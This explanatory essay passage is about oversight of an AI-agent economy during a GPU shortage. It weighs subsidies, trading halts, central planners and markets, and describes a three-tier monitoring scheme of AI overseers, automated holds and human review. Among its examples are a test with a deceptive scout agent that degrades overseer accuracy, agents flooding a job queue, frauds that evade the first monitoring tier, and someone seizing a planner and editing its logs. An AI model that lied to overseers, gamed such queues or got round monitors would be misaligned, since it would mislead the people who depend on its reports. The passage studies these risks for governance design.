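A regulator who wants to help the laboratory in the market has several options, but the obvious ones work badly. If the regulator froze the price at $6.50, A would want four hours and B one, but only two are available. If sellers then served whoever asked first, agents would have a reason to flood them with requests, as they did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment. A tax of $1 an hour wouldn't help either. Since the supply is fixed, the seller would receive $1 less and A would still buy both hours.

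A subsidy works better. If a public fund paid $2 towards B's first hour, the clearing price would rise to between $9 and $10, and A and B would buy one hour each. At a price of $9.50, the laboratory would pay $7.50 after the subsidy. Total value would fall from $19 to $18, so helping the laboratory would lose $1 of value as well as transfer $2 of public money.

Regulators can also halt trading, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast. But unused GPU-hours, unlike shares, can't be kept until trading resumes, so a halt would waste some of the little computing time left unless jobs that had already started could keep running.

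Someone could set a planner to count each dollar of benefit to the laboratory as $1.25, which would also give A and B one hour each. They could stop the plan with one command, although that would stop every job that depended on it. Bargaining has no such central control. A court can cancel a contract, a platform can exclude an agent, and the parties can agree in advance on who comes first in a shortage, but each of these affects only some of the deals.

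All of this assumes that people have time to act. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect that people often won't, and propose three tiers of oversight. AI overseers would watch trades as they happen, enforce simple rules and flag anything suspicious. Automated systems would then put these trades on hold and collect evidence. Human experts would review only the hardest cases, using tamper-proof records and standardized audit trails, which let an outsider reconstruct who decided what and why.

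If the agents made a million trades during the shortage and the first tier flagged one in a thousand, it would pass on 1,000 cases. If the second tier settled 95% of those, people would have 50 to review, which is manageable. But they would never see a fraud that the first tier missed.

The first tier could miss a lot if it believed what agents told it. In another test by Anthropic, an agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so contradictions could expose the liar. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. An overseer therefore needs data it can check for itself, such as meter readings from the data centre.

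Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, describes a paper that predicts the machine economy will outgrow people's ability to measure it and recommends designing systems that fall back to safe behaviour when oversight fails. During the shortage, agents that lost contact with their overseer could finish their current jobs but could not buy anything new.

### Keeping a crisis inside the agent economy

Another approach is to limit the damage in advance. Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether they were designed or emerged as companies deployed agents, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect that, without intervention, a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. A market crash like the one in 2010 could then spread quickly to people's jobs and savings.

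One proposal is to give agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. If the laboratory's agent held credits that could buy only computing time, a bidding panic could use up the credits but not the money for staff wages. The separation can't be complete, because an agent economy that had no effect on people would be of no use to them.

A separate currency would also let its designers decide how much each person starts with. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same budget and letting their agents bid for shared resources. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered an auction fair if nobody preferred someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. With equal budgets, the clinic that C represents could outbid A's rich client for an hour if it gave up other things.

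If the laboratory and the clinic won the two remaining hours, the total would fall from $19 to $13. Economists call this $6 difference the "price of fairness", though it measures the clinic's needs only by what the clinic could pay. Even with equal budgets, a better agent would get more for its credits, and the person with the weaker agent might not notice, as Project Deal showed. People without agents would get nothing unless someone acted for them, and a person with a hundred fake identities could collect a hundred budgets. To prevent such fraud, Tomašev and colleagues would require proof that each account belongs to a different person, which may mean scanning people's irises.

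### One overseer or many

The mechanism affects how far an overseer's mistakes spread. If the planner counted the laboratory's benefits twice, B would get both hours, even though they are worth $14 to the laboratory and $19 to A's principal. A could only complain. If B made the same mistake in a market and bought both hours, it could sell them to A once it noticed. But a regulator who capped the price for everyone could do as much damage to a market as the planner did to the plan.

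Deliberate misuse follows a similar pattern. Anyone who took control of the planner could give the hours to their friends and edit the log to hide it. In a market with several exchanges, they would have to control most of the exchanges or the regulator to do the same. Bargaining is the hardest to take over because it has no centre, but for that reason it is also nobody's job to notice that weaker agents keep losing.

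People who favour concentrated control argue that someone must be able to see the whole system and act before a problem spreads. Tomašev and colleagues give this view some support by pointing out that no single participant controls how permeable the agent economy becomes. Each company may gain by connecting its agents to the ordinary economy, even if everyone would be safer with a barrier between the two. Keeping the barrier takes coordination, which a central authority can impose.

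People who favour dispersed control fear a central authority more than a lack of coordination. Tomašev and colleagues report critics' view that government-led economic missions neglect the failures of centralised decision-making and tend to pick winners. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a traffic study in which a planner that controlled most of the vehicles could not find a strategy that both suited individual users and withstood competition, and decentralised competition was essential for the best overall result. One traffic problem can't settle the question for a whole economy, but it shows that a planner can control most of a system and still fail to run it well.

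Part of the disagreement is about which failures matter most. A single planner might have a 1% chance of failing disastrously each year, and everything would fail with it. A hundred independent markets with the same risk have a 63% chance of at least one failure a year, but almost no chance of all failing together. The average loss is the same. Dispersed control is safer if the main danger is a collapse or a seizure of power that people couldn't reverse, but concentrated control has more appeal if the main danger is a steady run of smaller harms that nobody has the authority to fix.

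The hundred markets must really be independent, though. If their agents and overseers all run on the same model, one flaw could make every market fail, and nobody would have a switch to stop them all.

A society could also separate the power to stop an economy from the power to run it, so that whoever controlled the planner couldn't disable the stop button. It would then have to decide who may use the button. If any one of five bodies can stop the economy, someone who gains control of one can shut everything down. Requiring three to agree makes misuse harder, but the economy may use up more of the remaining GPU-hours while they confer.
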